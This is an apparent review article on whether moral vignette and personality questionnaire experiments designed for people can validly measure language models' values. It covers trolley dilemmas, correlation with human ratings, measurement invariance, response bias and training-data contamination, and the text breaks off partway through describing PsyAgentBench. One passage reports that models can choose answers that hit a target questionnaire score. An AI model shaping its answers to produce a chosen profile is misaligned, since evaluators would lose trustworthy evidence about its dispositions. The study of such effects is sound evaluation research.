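# Validity problems when human vignette experiments are used to test the values of language models

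## Vignette studies and how they are given to language models

A vignette is a short written scenario that participants in an experiment read and judge. Psychologists usually write several versions that differ in one or more controlled features, then compare the answers. They have used this method for decades to study what influences people's judgements about causation, blame, and right and wrong. More recently, researchers have begun giving the same scenarios to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and drawing conclusions about the models' values from the replies. A port is a human experiment rewritten as prompts for a language model. Whether a port can support such conclusions is a question of validity, the psychologists' term for how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score.

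### Controlled scenarios

The best-known moral vignettes describe a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can push a large man off a footbridge, and his body will stop the trolley. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented both versions to 70,000 people. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed diverting the trolley and 51% endorsed pushing the man. The cause of this large gap cannot be identified from the two versions alone, because they differ in two ways. On the footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the bystander has to use physical force on him.

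In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) wrote a more closely matched pair of vignettes. In both versions, a man named Joe stands on the footbridge near a workman with a heavy backpack, and the workman falls, dies and stops the trolley. Joe pushes him with a pole in one version and uses a switch to open a trap door in the other. The versions differ only in whether Joe uses "personal force", meaning that his own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. Each participant read one version and rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Ratings were about 0.4 standard deviations lower for the pole. When an experimenter assigns versions at random, the groups differ in everything else only by chance, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the effect of the one feature that changed.

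A factorial design varies two or more features in every combination. It can reveal an interaction, which is the extent to which the effect of one feature depends on another. Greene and colleagues regrouped ratings of 19 older dilemmas by personal force and by whether the harm was a means or a side effect. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the averages were:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Difference |
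|---|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| Personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

The interaction, which can't be measured with a single pair of vignettes, is the difference between the two differences, 1.61 − 0.67 = 0.94. Using someone as a means lowered approval of an act by more than twice as much when the agent also used his own muscles than when he did not.

Experimenters who control the text of a vignette do not fully control what participants respond to. Some participants doubt that a body would stop a trolley, and they may judge the act less acceptable for that reason. Greene and colleagues therefore asked people to suspend disbelief, excluded those who reported that they could not, and asked the rest how the plan would probably turn out in real life. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* argues that a pattern of judgements is informative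 only if people make those judgements for broadly the same reasons, and that experimenters control those reasons mainly through the content of the dilemmas.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found the personal-force effect in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, although the evidence for the interaction was firm only in the Western group. More than half of the 27,502 participants already knew dilemmas of this type. The main analysis excluded them, but the personal-force effect also appeared when they were included.

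### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling an enormous die on which likelier words take up more sides. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0 the software picks the likeliest token, so answers vary little, while at 1 it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged.

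Those probabilities come from several stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the kinds of response that human raters prefer more likely. So a rating of a vignette reflects both what people have written about similar cases and what the developer rewarded afterwards. The later stages can move moral answers away from people's as well as towards them. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, only the later of which was trained with human feedback. Agreement with people on stories about causation rose from 37.8% in the earlier version to 41.3% in the later one, but on moral stories it fell from 32.3% to 20.2%. The margins of error for the moral stories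 are wide because there were only 62 of them.

### The steps of a port

To adapt a vignette experiment for language models, researchers first choose the vignettes. Published ones are convenient because they already have human ratings. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026), a study of six models, used 90 vignettes from a standard set, each describing a violation of one kind of moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Nie and colleagues transcribed 206 stories from 24 papers and had experts mark the controlled features in each, which let them estimate how much each feature affected a model's answers. Other researchers write new vignettes, which people must then rate.

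The instructions given to a model are rarely an exact copy of what the human participants saw. In the footbridge study, for instance, participants had a diagram beside the text. Oliver and colleagues told each model that it was taking part in an observational study of ethical decision-making and that its responses should reflect consistent, learned patterns of moral reasoning. The instructions also determine whether the model is asked how wrong an act is or how wrong people would think it is, which are different questions even though they can look interchangeable.

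Studies differ in how they collect a model's answers. Oliver and colleagues asked for one point on a five-point scale and a one-sentence justification without hedging. For yes-or-no questions, Nie and colleagues measured the probabilities some models gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, then rescaled them to add up to 1. Chat models had to write out a label instead, and the researchers warn against comparing results across the two methods.

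Then the researcher collects answers, usually several per item. Oliver and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and ran the whole set five times in different orders. Stability, where 1 means the same ratings in every run, ranged from .51 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to .77 for GPT-4. Gemini scored only .05 on the loyalty vignettes, so a single run would have shown almost nothing about how it ranks acts of disloyalty. In one part of *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used a temperature of 1 and repeated each scenario 500 times.

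A program has to turn the replies into numbers, which it can't do if the model refuses, answers at length without giving a rating, or gives one that is off the scale. When Dillion and colleagues asked models for whole distributions of ratings, they reran a prompt once if the reply was unusable and recorded the item as missing if the second attempt also failed. One of these prompts asked for the share of people who would choose each point on the scale, and the model Qwen-3-32B gave usable output for only 81 of 144 scenarios. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, by Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, reports results only for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 because Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not generate usable answers. Missing replies can bias the results, because if a model declines the most disturbing scenarios, its average score is based only on the milder ones.

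The last step is to score the model's answers and compare them with people's, and the choice of score can affect how humanlike the model looks. Many studies report a correlation between the model's ratings and average human ratings. Nie and colleagues instead classed each story as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", using "ambiguous" when between 40% and 60% of people said yes. They then counted how often the model's class matched the human one. GPT-4 matched people on 41.9% of the moral stories, compared with about a third expected from random guessing among the three classes.

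### The correlation of .95

Much of the later debate goes back to *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings. The scenarios came from five published papers and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, an essay on this literature, the prompt consisted of an instruction, four worked examples from a pool of sixteen that the researchers had set aside, and then the new scenario. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human averages at .95. An older language model had reached .79 on a cruder task with only two possible ratings, and GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a system built for moral judgement. To check whether the model had memorised the scenarios,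 the researchers gave it the opening words of a scenario, and it did not complete the text as published.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. At .95, a straight line drawn from the model's ratings accounts for about 90% of the variance in the human averages (.95 squared). GPT-3.5's ratings therefore contained a lot of information about which of these acts people think are worse than others. In a 2026 follow-up with 144 scenarios and 727 participants in the United States, Dillion and colleagues found similarly high correlations, from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. They had newly written 72 of the scenarios, partly in response to a critical study by Schröder and colleagues that used reworded items. On these new scenarios the correlations ranged from .89 to .95, so recall of the published sentences cannot be the whole explanation.

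The high correlation does not show that the model's ratings match people's, because it would stay the same if every one of the model's ratings were doubled or raised by a point. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a comparison of two OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original study, with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations, mostly by being more extreme. One model used only nine distinct values, compared with 57 among the human averages.

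A high correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a model responds to the controlled features of vignettes as people do. In a set of scenarios that runs from cruelty to rescue, the very large differences between items dominate the correlation. A model that ignored personal force could still come close to .95 on such a set, because the effect of personal force is small compared with the difference between theft and saving a life. Psychologists write vignettes in matched versions to measure effects of that size. Nie and colleagues found that newer models agreed with people more often overall but weighted individual features quite differently from people.

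Dillion and colleagues cautioned in their 2023 article that their result was "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral ratings may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are plain in the text, such as whether someone acts on purpose, causes damage, or makes a vulnerable person suffer. GPT-3.5's ratings matched people's less closely where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

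Later studies that gave human vignettes to language models had uneven results. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight human studies with four models and found that how closely the models matched human answers varied by experiment. Other studies used new scenarios, such as the self-driving-car dilemmas in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. The standard of comparison changed less than the scenarios did. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that they focus primarily on whether models can match human judgements on curated scenarios.

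### Three conclusions from the same numbers

Researchers can draw three different conclusions from a match between a model's judgements and people's. The most ambitious for psychology is that a model can stand in for human participants. To support this conclusion, the model's answers would have to match people's on average, vary as people's do, and respond as people's would to a manipulation that nobody has yet tried. The 2023 article did not draw this conclusion, on the ground that any one model can act as only a single participant.

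A more modest conclusion is that a model can predict the average human judgement. The evidence for this is good, at least for short, clear scenarios and participants in the United States. The 2026 follow-up by Dillion and colleagues also shows that predicting people's judgements can be very different from standing in for them. When they asked models for a rating 500 times, the spread of the answers was a poor match for the spread among people. The match was generally much better when they asked the same models to estimate how human ratings would be distributed.

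The third conclusion is that the model has values of its own. These can be dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to respond in certain ways across situations, whatever produces them inside the model. They need not involve feelings or convictions. An alignment claim states that a model has, lacks or will act on certain values, and is offered as evidence about the model's safety or fitness for use. Such a claim depends on this third conclusion. For example, a hospital deciding whether to let a model handle its waiting list needs to know how the model will treat patients, not how well it can predict the results of a survey about waiting lists.

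Evidence for the first two conclusions does not establish the third. A pollster can forecast an election to within a point without sharing any of the voters' opinions, and a model trained on billions of human sentences is well placed to predict moral ratings without sharing the values behind them. The worked examples in the 2023 prompt make it more plausible that the model was predicting human ratings, since they showed it how to fill in the scale before it rated anything. A poor match with human averages does not count against the third conclusion either, because a model with firm values that few people share would also match poorly.

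Cases where people have no settled answer are somewhat more informative, because models have less of a consensus to reproduce. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that models tended to agree with human judgement when a scenario was clear. In ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but a few large commercial ones shared a set of clear preferences. Those preferences may be dispositions, but similar training data or rater feedback could have produced the same answers without creating a tendency that extends to other scenarios.

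Researchers do not always separate conclusions about a model's ratings from conclusions about its dispositions. Oliver and colleagues write that language models do not, as such, hold moral values, since they only predict the next token, but still offer their results as guidance for choosing between models in morally sensitive uses. That guidance is sound only if a model's ratings of 90 one-line misdeeds predict the advice it is disposed to give a user with a real problem.

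## What a score is taken to measure

When researchers average a model's ratings of disloyal acts and report the result as its concern for loyalty, they are inferring a construct, or unobserved property, from the points the model chose on a scale. Whether the score measures that construct is a question of construct validity, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what evidence construct validity requires.

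### Standards of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), proposed a way to judge tests of properties such as anxiety, which have no agreed measure. They compared test results with a theory of how the construct relates to other things, and called these expected relations a nomological network. Scores on a test of concern for fairness, for example, should rise with scores on other fairness tests, have little to do with squeamishness, and help predict how people divide money. Each relation that holds supports both the test and the theory, while a missing one shows a fault in at least one of them. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, point out that psychologists built these networks for human constructs. A network for language models might share no constructs with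 them.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 have already done badly on one check of this kind. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, Nunes and colleagues gave both models a questionnaire about abstract moral values and a set of vignettes based on the same theory. Within each test, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the models' scores on one test explained only 1% to 10% of the variance in their scores on the other, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

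Samuel Messick argued in his 1989 chapter *Validity* that validity is a single judgement, based on all the kinds of evidence, about whether a particular interpretation and use of a score are justified. He counted the consequences of using the test as part of that evidence. He also described two ways a test can fail. It may cover too little of its construct, as a driving test on an empty road would, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as maths scores do when the questions are hard to read.

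Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), broke the judgement of validity into a chain of inferences that each need support. In a vignette study, the first inference is from a model's replies to a score, the second is from that score to the score the model would get on all vignettes of the same kind, the third is from vignettes to real cases, and the fourth is from real cases to a decision. If a hospital chose a model for its waiting list because of the model's fairness ratings, it would depend on all four inferences, but collecting more ratings would strengthen only the first two.

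Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish this, since something else may produce them. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, apply the standard to language models. They observe that a model will always give some response, so researchers can always compute its average psychopathy score, whether or not it has such a trait.

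### Equal scores from unequal levels

Even if people and a model both have some concern for fairness, the same score may reflect different amounts of it. Psychologists study this problem with a simple equation for the answer to one item:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer, such as a rating from 1 to 7 of how wrong it is to split a bonus unequally. The respondent's level of the construct is η (eta). The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit, and the intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero. Everything else that affects the answer, including chance, goes into ε (epsilon), which averages zero.

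A test has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct in the same way in both groups, so that anyone with a given η has the same chance of giving each answer. If τ or λ differs between the groups, this condition fails. In the following invented example, a group of people and three models all give an average rating of 5:

| Respondent | τ | λ | η | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
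| Average person | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
| Model A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 1 × 1 = 5 |
| Model B | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 0 | any value | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The average person and three language models could all give a rating of 5 for different reasons, and their scores would not distinguish them. Model A has a third of the average person's concern for fairness but starts two points higher on the scale. Model B has twice the average person's concern, but its ratings respond half as strongly to that concern. Model C would answer 5 whatever its level of concern, so its rating contains no information about that concern.

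*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes metric invariance, one of the weaker forms of invariance, in which the loadings match but the intercepts and noise may differ. Metric invariance allows researchers to compare how η relates to other variables in each group, but they also need equal intercepts to say that a model cares more or less about fairness than people do.

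Comparing matched versions of a vignette removes part of the problem. If a model adds two points to every rating, the extra points cancel out when a researcher subtracts its rating of one version from its rating of the other. But subtraction does not correct for how widely a model spreads its ratings. A model that tends to use the ends of the scale may show a larger effect of personal force than people do, even if it gives personal force no more weight.

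Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance, because human tests often lack it too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a human index of "emancipative values" that is not invariant across countries and cultural zones. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. A lack of invariance therefore does not by itself show that a model has no values, but it does undermine the claim that the model scores higher or lower than people on the same property.

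### Looking for human factors in model answers

To estimate loadings, researchers need many respondents with different levels of the construct. They then use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, answers to personality questionnaires tend to form five groups, known as the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. If a model's answers do not form the same groups, researchers have little reason to think the questionnaire measures the same traits in it. But a single model is arguably a single respondent, so researchers have to create the variation themselves, and their results depend on how they do it.

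Sühr and colleagues first checked whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered personality questionnaires consistently. These questionnaires include items that point in opposite directions, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The researchers measured how much each respondent tended to agree with both. Among about a million people, the average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6 on a five-point scale, and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4's tendency was stronger than that of 89% of people.

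They then had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters, each described in a few short statements. No model's answers formed the five groups. The researchers measured how well the five-trait structure fit the answers, using an index on which .95 is the conventional standard. GPT-4 scored between .53 and .58, and the other models between .24 and .36. People's answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short, at .71. When the researchers analysed one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's (.78 and .79). Allowing for the subscales within each trait raised the human figure to .90 but lowered GPT-4's to .55.

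Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire, would not have revealed any of this. It measures how consistently the items in a scale go together, with a maximum of 1. Alpha was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, compared with .87 for people, so anyone who looked only at alpha would have concluded that the test worked better on Llama 2 than on people.

Peereboom and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom and about 400 times to each of three GPT models, changing the temperature at random between runs to create variation. One questionnaire covered six general traits and the other covered dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, which ruled out factor analysis. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common to justify looking for factors. On the general questionnaire,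 the largest factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it reflected the direction of the wording more than any trait.

In the same data, GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty and "entitlement rage". Cruelty is an unlikely explanation, because runs with higher scores on the dark traits also had higher scores for honesty and humility (correlations of about .41). In people, these correlations were negative (−.33 to −.57). A safety researcher who looked only at the averages might have reported the model as dangerous.

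The absence of the factors found in humans from these data is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing the temperature mostly changes how random a model's answers are, and researchers would not expect to find the dimensions of human personality by testing one person 400 times. Peereboom and colleagues accept that their analysis depends on treating each model as a population.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) avoids this assumption by treating each of 56 models as one respondent and comparing them with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. It adds a term for response bias to the equation. Response bias is a respondent's tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item is about. A real difference in a trait pushes answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions, while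 response bias pushes them the same way. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item. For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 in people and +.68 in models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the systematic differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models.

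Meyer and colleagues also explain the misleading alphas. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the consistency of the models' answers depended almost entirely on how many items were reversed (a correlation of −.95). Consistency was high when all the items were keyed in the same direction and close to zero when half were reversed. The bias was smaller in commercial models than in open ones, but even leading models such as GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different profiles on forward and reversed items.

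Sets of moral vignettes often contain no reversed items. All 90 vignettes that Oliver and colleagues used describe violations, so a model that tended to give high ratings on any scale would appear to have strict moral values.

Models' answers have a structure of their own. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in their scores. It appeared in tests of empathy, mindfulness, personality and much else. The dimension seems to reflect partly how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience and partly how socially desirable its answers are. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in whether their developers trained them to deny having feelings.

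### Evidence that human tests can work

Sometimes the human structure reappears. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that all 30 models with a usable factor solution reproduced the structure of a work-performance questionnaire better than chance. The average match was .83, where 1 is a perfect match and chance gave .37. For a questionnaire on engagement at work, the match was higher, at .86, but chance gave .76 and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. A high match therefore means little unless it is compared with chance.

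*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for giving human tests to language models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related properties, such as aggression and creativity. Each model answered under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instructions and five ways of presenting the response scale.

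They then checked the relations that Cronbach and Meehl's approach requires. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. Correlations between different traits were about .5 lower, which exceeded the minimum difference of .40 that the researchers had set. Agreeableness scores also fell as aggression scores rose, as they do in people. Models without instruction training failed, with average correlations between the two questionnaires close to zero. These contrasts suggest that personality scores from models are not always noise.

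The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues because the two groups studied different kinds of variation, though with the same 300-item questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues showed that when a prompt changes a model's score on one test, its score on a related test changes in the expected direction. This requires a good grasp of which answers go together in a person, so their findings support using models to portray people. Meyer and colleagues compared models that had no biography to follow, and the differences between them came mostly from response bias. An alignment claim about a deployed model is closer to this second situation.

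Neither result transfers directly to moral vignettes. Many personality items, such as one about liking parties, assume the respondent has a body and a social life, whereas a model can judge a theft without either. However, the content of vignettes raises a problem that personality questionnaires do not have.

### Features picked out in advance

Someone who writes a vignette has already decided what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the writer leaves out background detail, chooses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and frames the story as a dilemma that ends in a choice. Readers also assume that whatever remains is there for a reason. A vignette may state that a clerk lied to a pensioner about her savings, whereas a model working at a bank would see a balance, a letter and a date that doesn't fit, and would have to detect the lie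 before judging it. In Messick's terms, the vignette covers too little of the construct. Of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only one required models to extract the morally relevant details from raw information.

In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training responded to 12 published vignettes. They completed five tasks for each vignette: listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a judgement, and saying what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses without knowing who or what had written them. Four of the six models did better than people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with an advantage equivalent to winning about 58% of direct comparisons. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five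 tasks.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that avoided loaded language and embedded the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time no model beat people at picking out the relevant features, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, to the equivalent of winning about 41% of comparisons with people. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. No model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

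This reversal suggests that published vignettes make some models look better than they are, but it doesn't show why. The new scenarios were both unfamiliar and less clearly signposted, so either change could have lowered the models' performance. The researchers also used the best of several human responses to each scenario as the human benchmark. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than other people on any task. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill with everyday problems, or perhaps the people comparing the responses could not recognise better moral reasoning. If they could not, their preferences are a doubtful measure of moral reasoning in models too.

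*MOREBENCH* (2025) replaces such preferences with explicit criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes one thing good reasoning about the scenario should include or avoid, such as mentioning a particular person the decision affects. A language model then checks which criteria another model's reasoning meets. The main results concern thinking traces, the text a reasoning model generates before its final answer.

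Across 14 models, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Part of the gap between the first figure and the other two comes from the scoring, because a trace can avoid harmful advice by leaving things out but must state a consideration to get credit for it. Even so, in scenarios that averaged only 195 words, the models missed nearly half of the considerations that experts thought relevant, which a test that recorded only verdicts would not have shown.

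To test the benchmark's criteria, experts also wrote good reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets scored almost the same (.53 and .55), so the criteria do not seem to favor a particular verdict. Length is a more serious problem. Longer traces meet more criteria, and in three of the five model families the smallest model scored highest. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five. For many commercial models, the available trace is also only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score for identifying considerations (32.1%) may therefore reflect what its summaries left out as well as what the model missed.

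### Whether a disposition is enough

Defenders of using human vignette experiments on models can reply that much of this criticism rests on too strict a definition of a value, because a value in a model need only be a disposition. This answers the objection that models have no feelings. It also weakens the argument based on the absence of human factors in models' answers, since a model's tendencies could be stable and still group together differently from people's. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too early that models lack dispositions, and suggest that tests designed for models might find some. But this reply also removes the basis for comparing models with people, because if a model's "fairness" is a different kind of tendency from people's, a score of 5 does not measure the same thing in both.

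Borsboom and colleagues' standard is harder to satisfy in this way. If "disposed to condemn unfairness" merely summarises a model's ratings, it can't be their cause. The defender has to say that something inside the model produces the ratings and would produce similar responses elsewhere. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support, since it finds that concepts such as care and fairness correspond to separate directions in models' internal activity. But a model would need such representations even if it were only predicting what people condemn. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it.

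A stable score may still reflect response bias, because response bias is stable too. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias had much the same direction and size across similar questionnaires. A tendency to pick the higher number is a disposition, but it isn't a moral value. To tell such a bias from a moral value, researchers need items on which the two would lead to different answers, such as acts of kindness mixed in with the violations.

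The reply also leaves open how far a disposition extends. Nunes and colleagues found a weak link between questionnaire and vignette scores, which two narrow tendencies would explain better than a single broad value. Kilov and colleagues' results suggest that a tendency to condemn dishonesty may also depend on the word "lie" appearing in the text. A model with that tendency would rate every dishonest clerk in a set of vignettes as wrong, but could still overlook the bank letter whose date doesn't fit.

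## When the model has already read the study

A model may also condemn a dishonest clerk because it has read an experiment about dishonest clerks and learned how the participants answered. Well-known vignettes appear in articles, textbooks and lecture notes, usually next to the result. Contamination means that a study's items, results or general design appear in the training data and may influence the model's answers. Human participants can have the same problem, but Bago and colleagues could ask people whether they already knew trolley dilemmas and separately analyse those who did not. Researchers cannot do this with GPT-4, because they have no copy that has never read about the dilemmas.

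### Items, results and scripts

A model could have learned the items, the result or a script from the footbridge experiment by Greene and colleagues. The items are the actual sentences about Joe and the workman with the heavy backpack. The result includes how much less acceptable people found the act when Joe used the pole. A script is a general idea of what such experiments are supposed to show. Here it might be that when two stories differ only in how physically someone causes a death, the more physical killing should get the worse rating.

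Researchers can try to tell whether a model is relying on memorised sentences, a memorised result or a learned script by using a counterfactual version, which keeps the structure of a known experiment but has invented content the model is unlikely to have seen. Suppose grain from a silo is about to bury five people, and a worker can block the chute with a colleague's body, by shoving him in or by opening a hatch under him. A model relying on memorised sentences should no longer show the effect of personal force, because it has no stored text about the silo case to draw on. A model relying on the memorised result should show an effect close to the published size in the original story, and the effect should fade as the new story becomes harder to recognise. A model that had learned the script should still show the effect in the silo story, perhaps more strongly, because no memorised figure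 would limit it.

A model that is really disposed to judge personal force harshly would show the effect in the silo scenario too. Counterfactual versions are therefore better for ruling out such a disposition than for confirming it.

Tests for contamination usually detect only one of these kinds of knowledge. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's memory of the items by giving it the opening words of their scenarios. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test for knowledge of the result. The researchers gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, although a model could also get that close by guessing.

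Researchers can test for a script by asking a model what an experiment is about. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies that simulate groups of people with language models, includes such a test. Six recent models correctly inferred the aim from the studies' instructions in 65.2% of cases. Earlier models scored 50.8% in a pilot that covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the change of studies.

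### What models know about questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires that researchers often give to language models: the Big Five Inventory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

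Two of the tasks tested memory of the items. In one, the model received a questionnaire's name and an item's number and had to write out the item. The researchers then scored how close its text was in meaning to the original, with a maximum score of 1. In the other, they removed the most informative word from an item and asked the model to supply it. Two more tasks tested whether the model knew which trait or value an item measures and how many points each answer earns. In the last task, the model had to choose the answer that would produce a target score.

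| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item (similarity) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a short description of the trait |
| Supply the missing word (share correct) | .39 | .79 | No baseline for an uncontaminated model |
| Match an item to its trait (F1, where 1 is perfect) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 by chance with five traits |
| Give the points for each answer (average error) | .44 | .01 | 1.60 by chance on a five-point scale |
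| Hit a target score (average error) | .45 | .10 | 1.73 by chance on a five-point scale |

The average similarity of .31 is weak evidence that models had memorised the items, because a definition of the trait, written without trying to reproduce the item, scores .32. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the one closest to moral vignettes, models averaged .17 and the definitions .30. But models differed widely. GPT-5 scored .67 on the Big Five Inventory, about twice the baseline, and supplied 84% of the missing words. The task could also miss some memorised items, since a model may know an item without knowing its number in the questionnaire.

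Models did far better at matching items to traits, but comparing their scores with chance reveals little about where that ability came from. Anyone who understands English can work out that an item about being talkative measures extraversion. To show that models had memorised the key, Han and colleagues would have needed to test them on newly written items too and find that they did worse on those. The scoring task has a similar weakness, because the prompt named the trait and told the model to reverse the points where necessary. For most of the models, these results are at least as consistent with a good understanding of what questionnaires measure as with the strong contamination the researchers infer.

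A model that can tell what a questionnaire item measures, and which answer earns which score, can produce almost any profile. Rewriting the items would not prevent this, because the ability does not depend on the original wording. The experiment does not show whether models use the ability when nobody asks them to aim for a score. The results of Meyer and colleagues suggest that they often don't, since the models contradicted themselves on reversed items, and a model using the scoring key to present a consistent personality would not have done so.

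### Naming the experiment and replacing its content

To find out whether a model's knowledge of an experiment affects its answers, researchers have to vary how easily the model can use that knowledge. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models. In half of the trials, the prompt named the experiment, for example by describing the model as a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the other half, the prompt presented the same task as routine work. Each task also had a textbook version and a counterfactual version, and Bose used both versions with both kinds of prompt.

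In Solomon Asch's original experiment, several actors gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched a reference line, and then the participant answered. About a third of the participants went along with the group. In PsyAgentBench, five scripted "participants" gave a wrong answer before the model replied, and the counterfactual version replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

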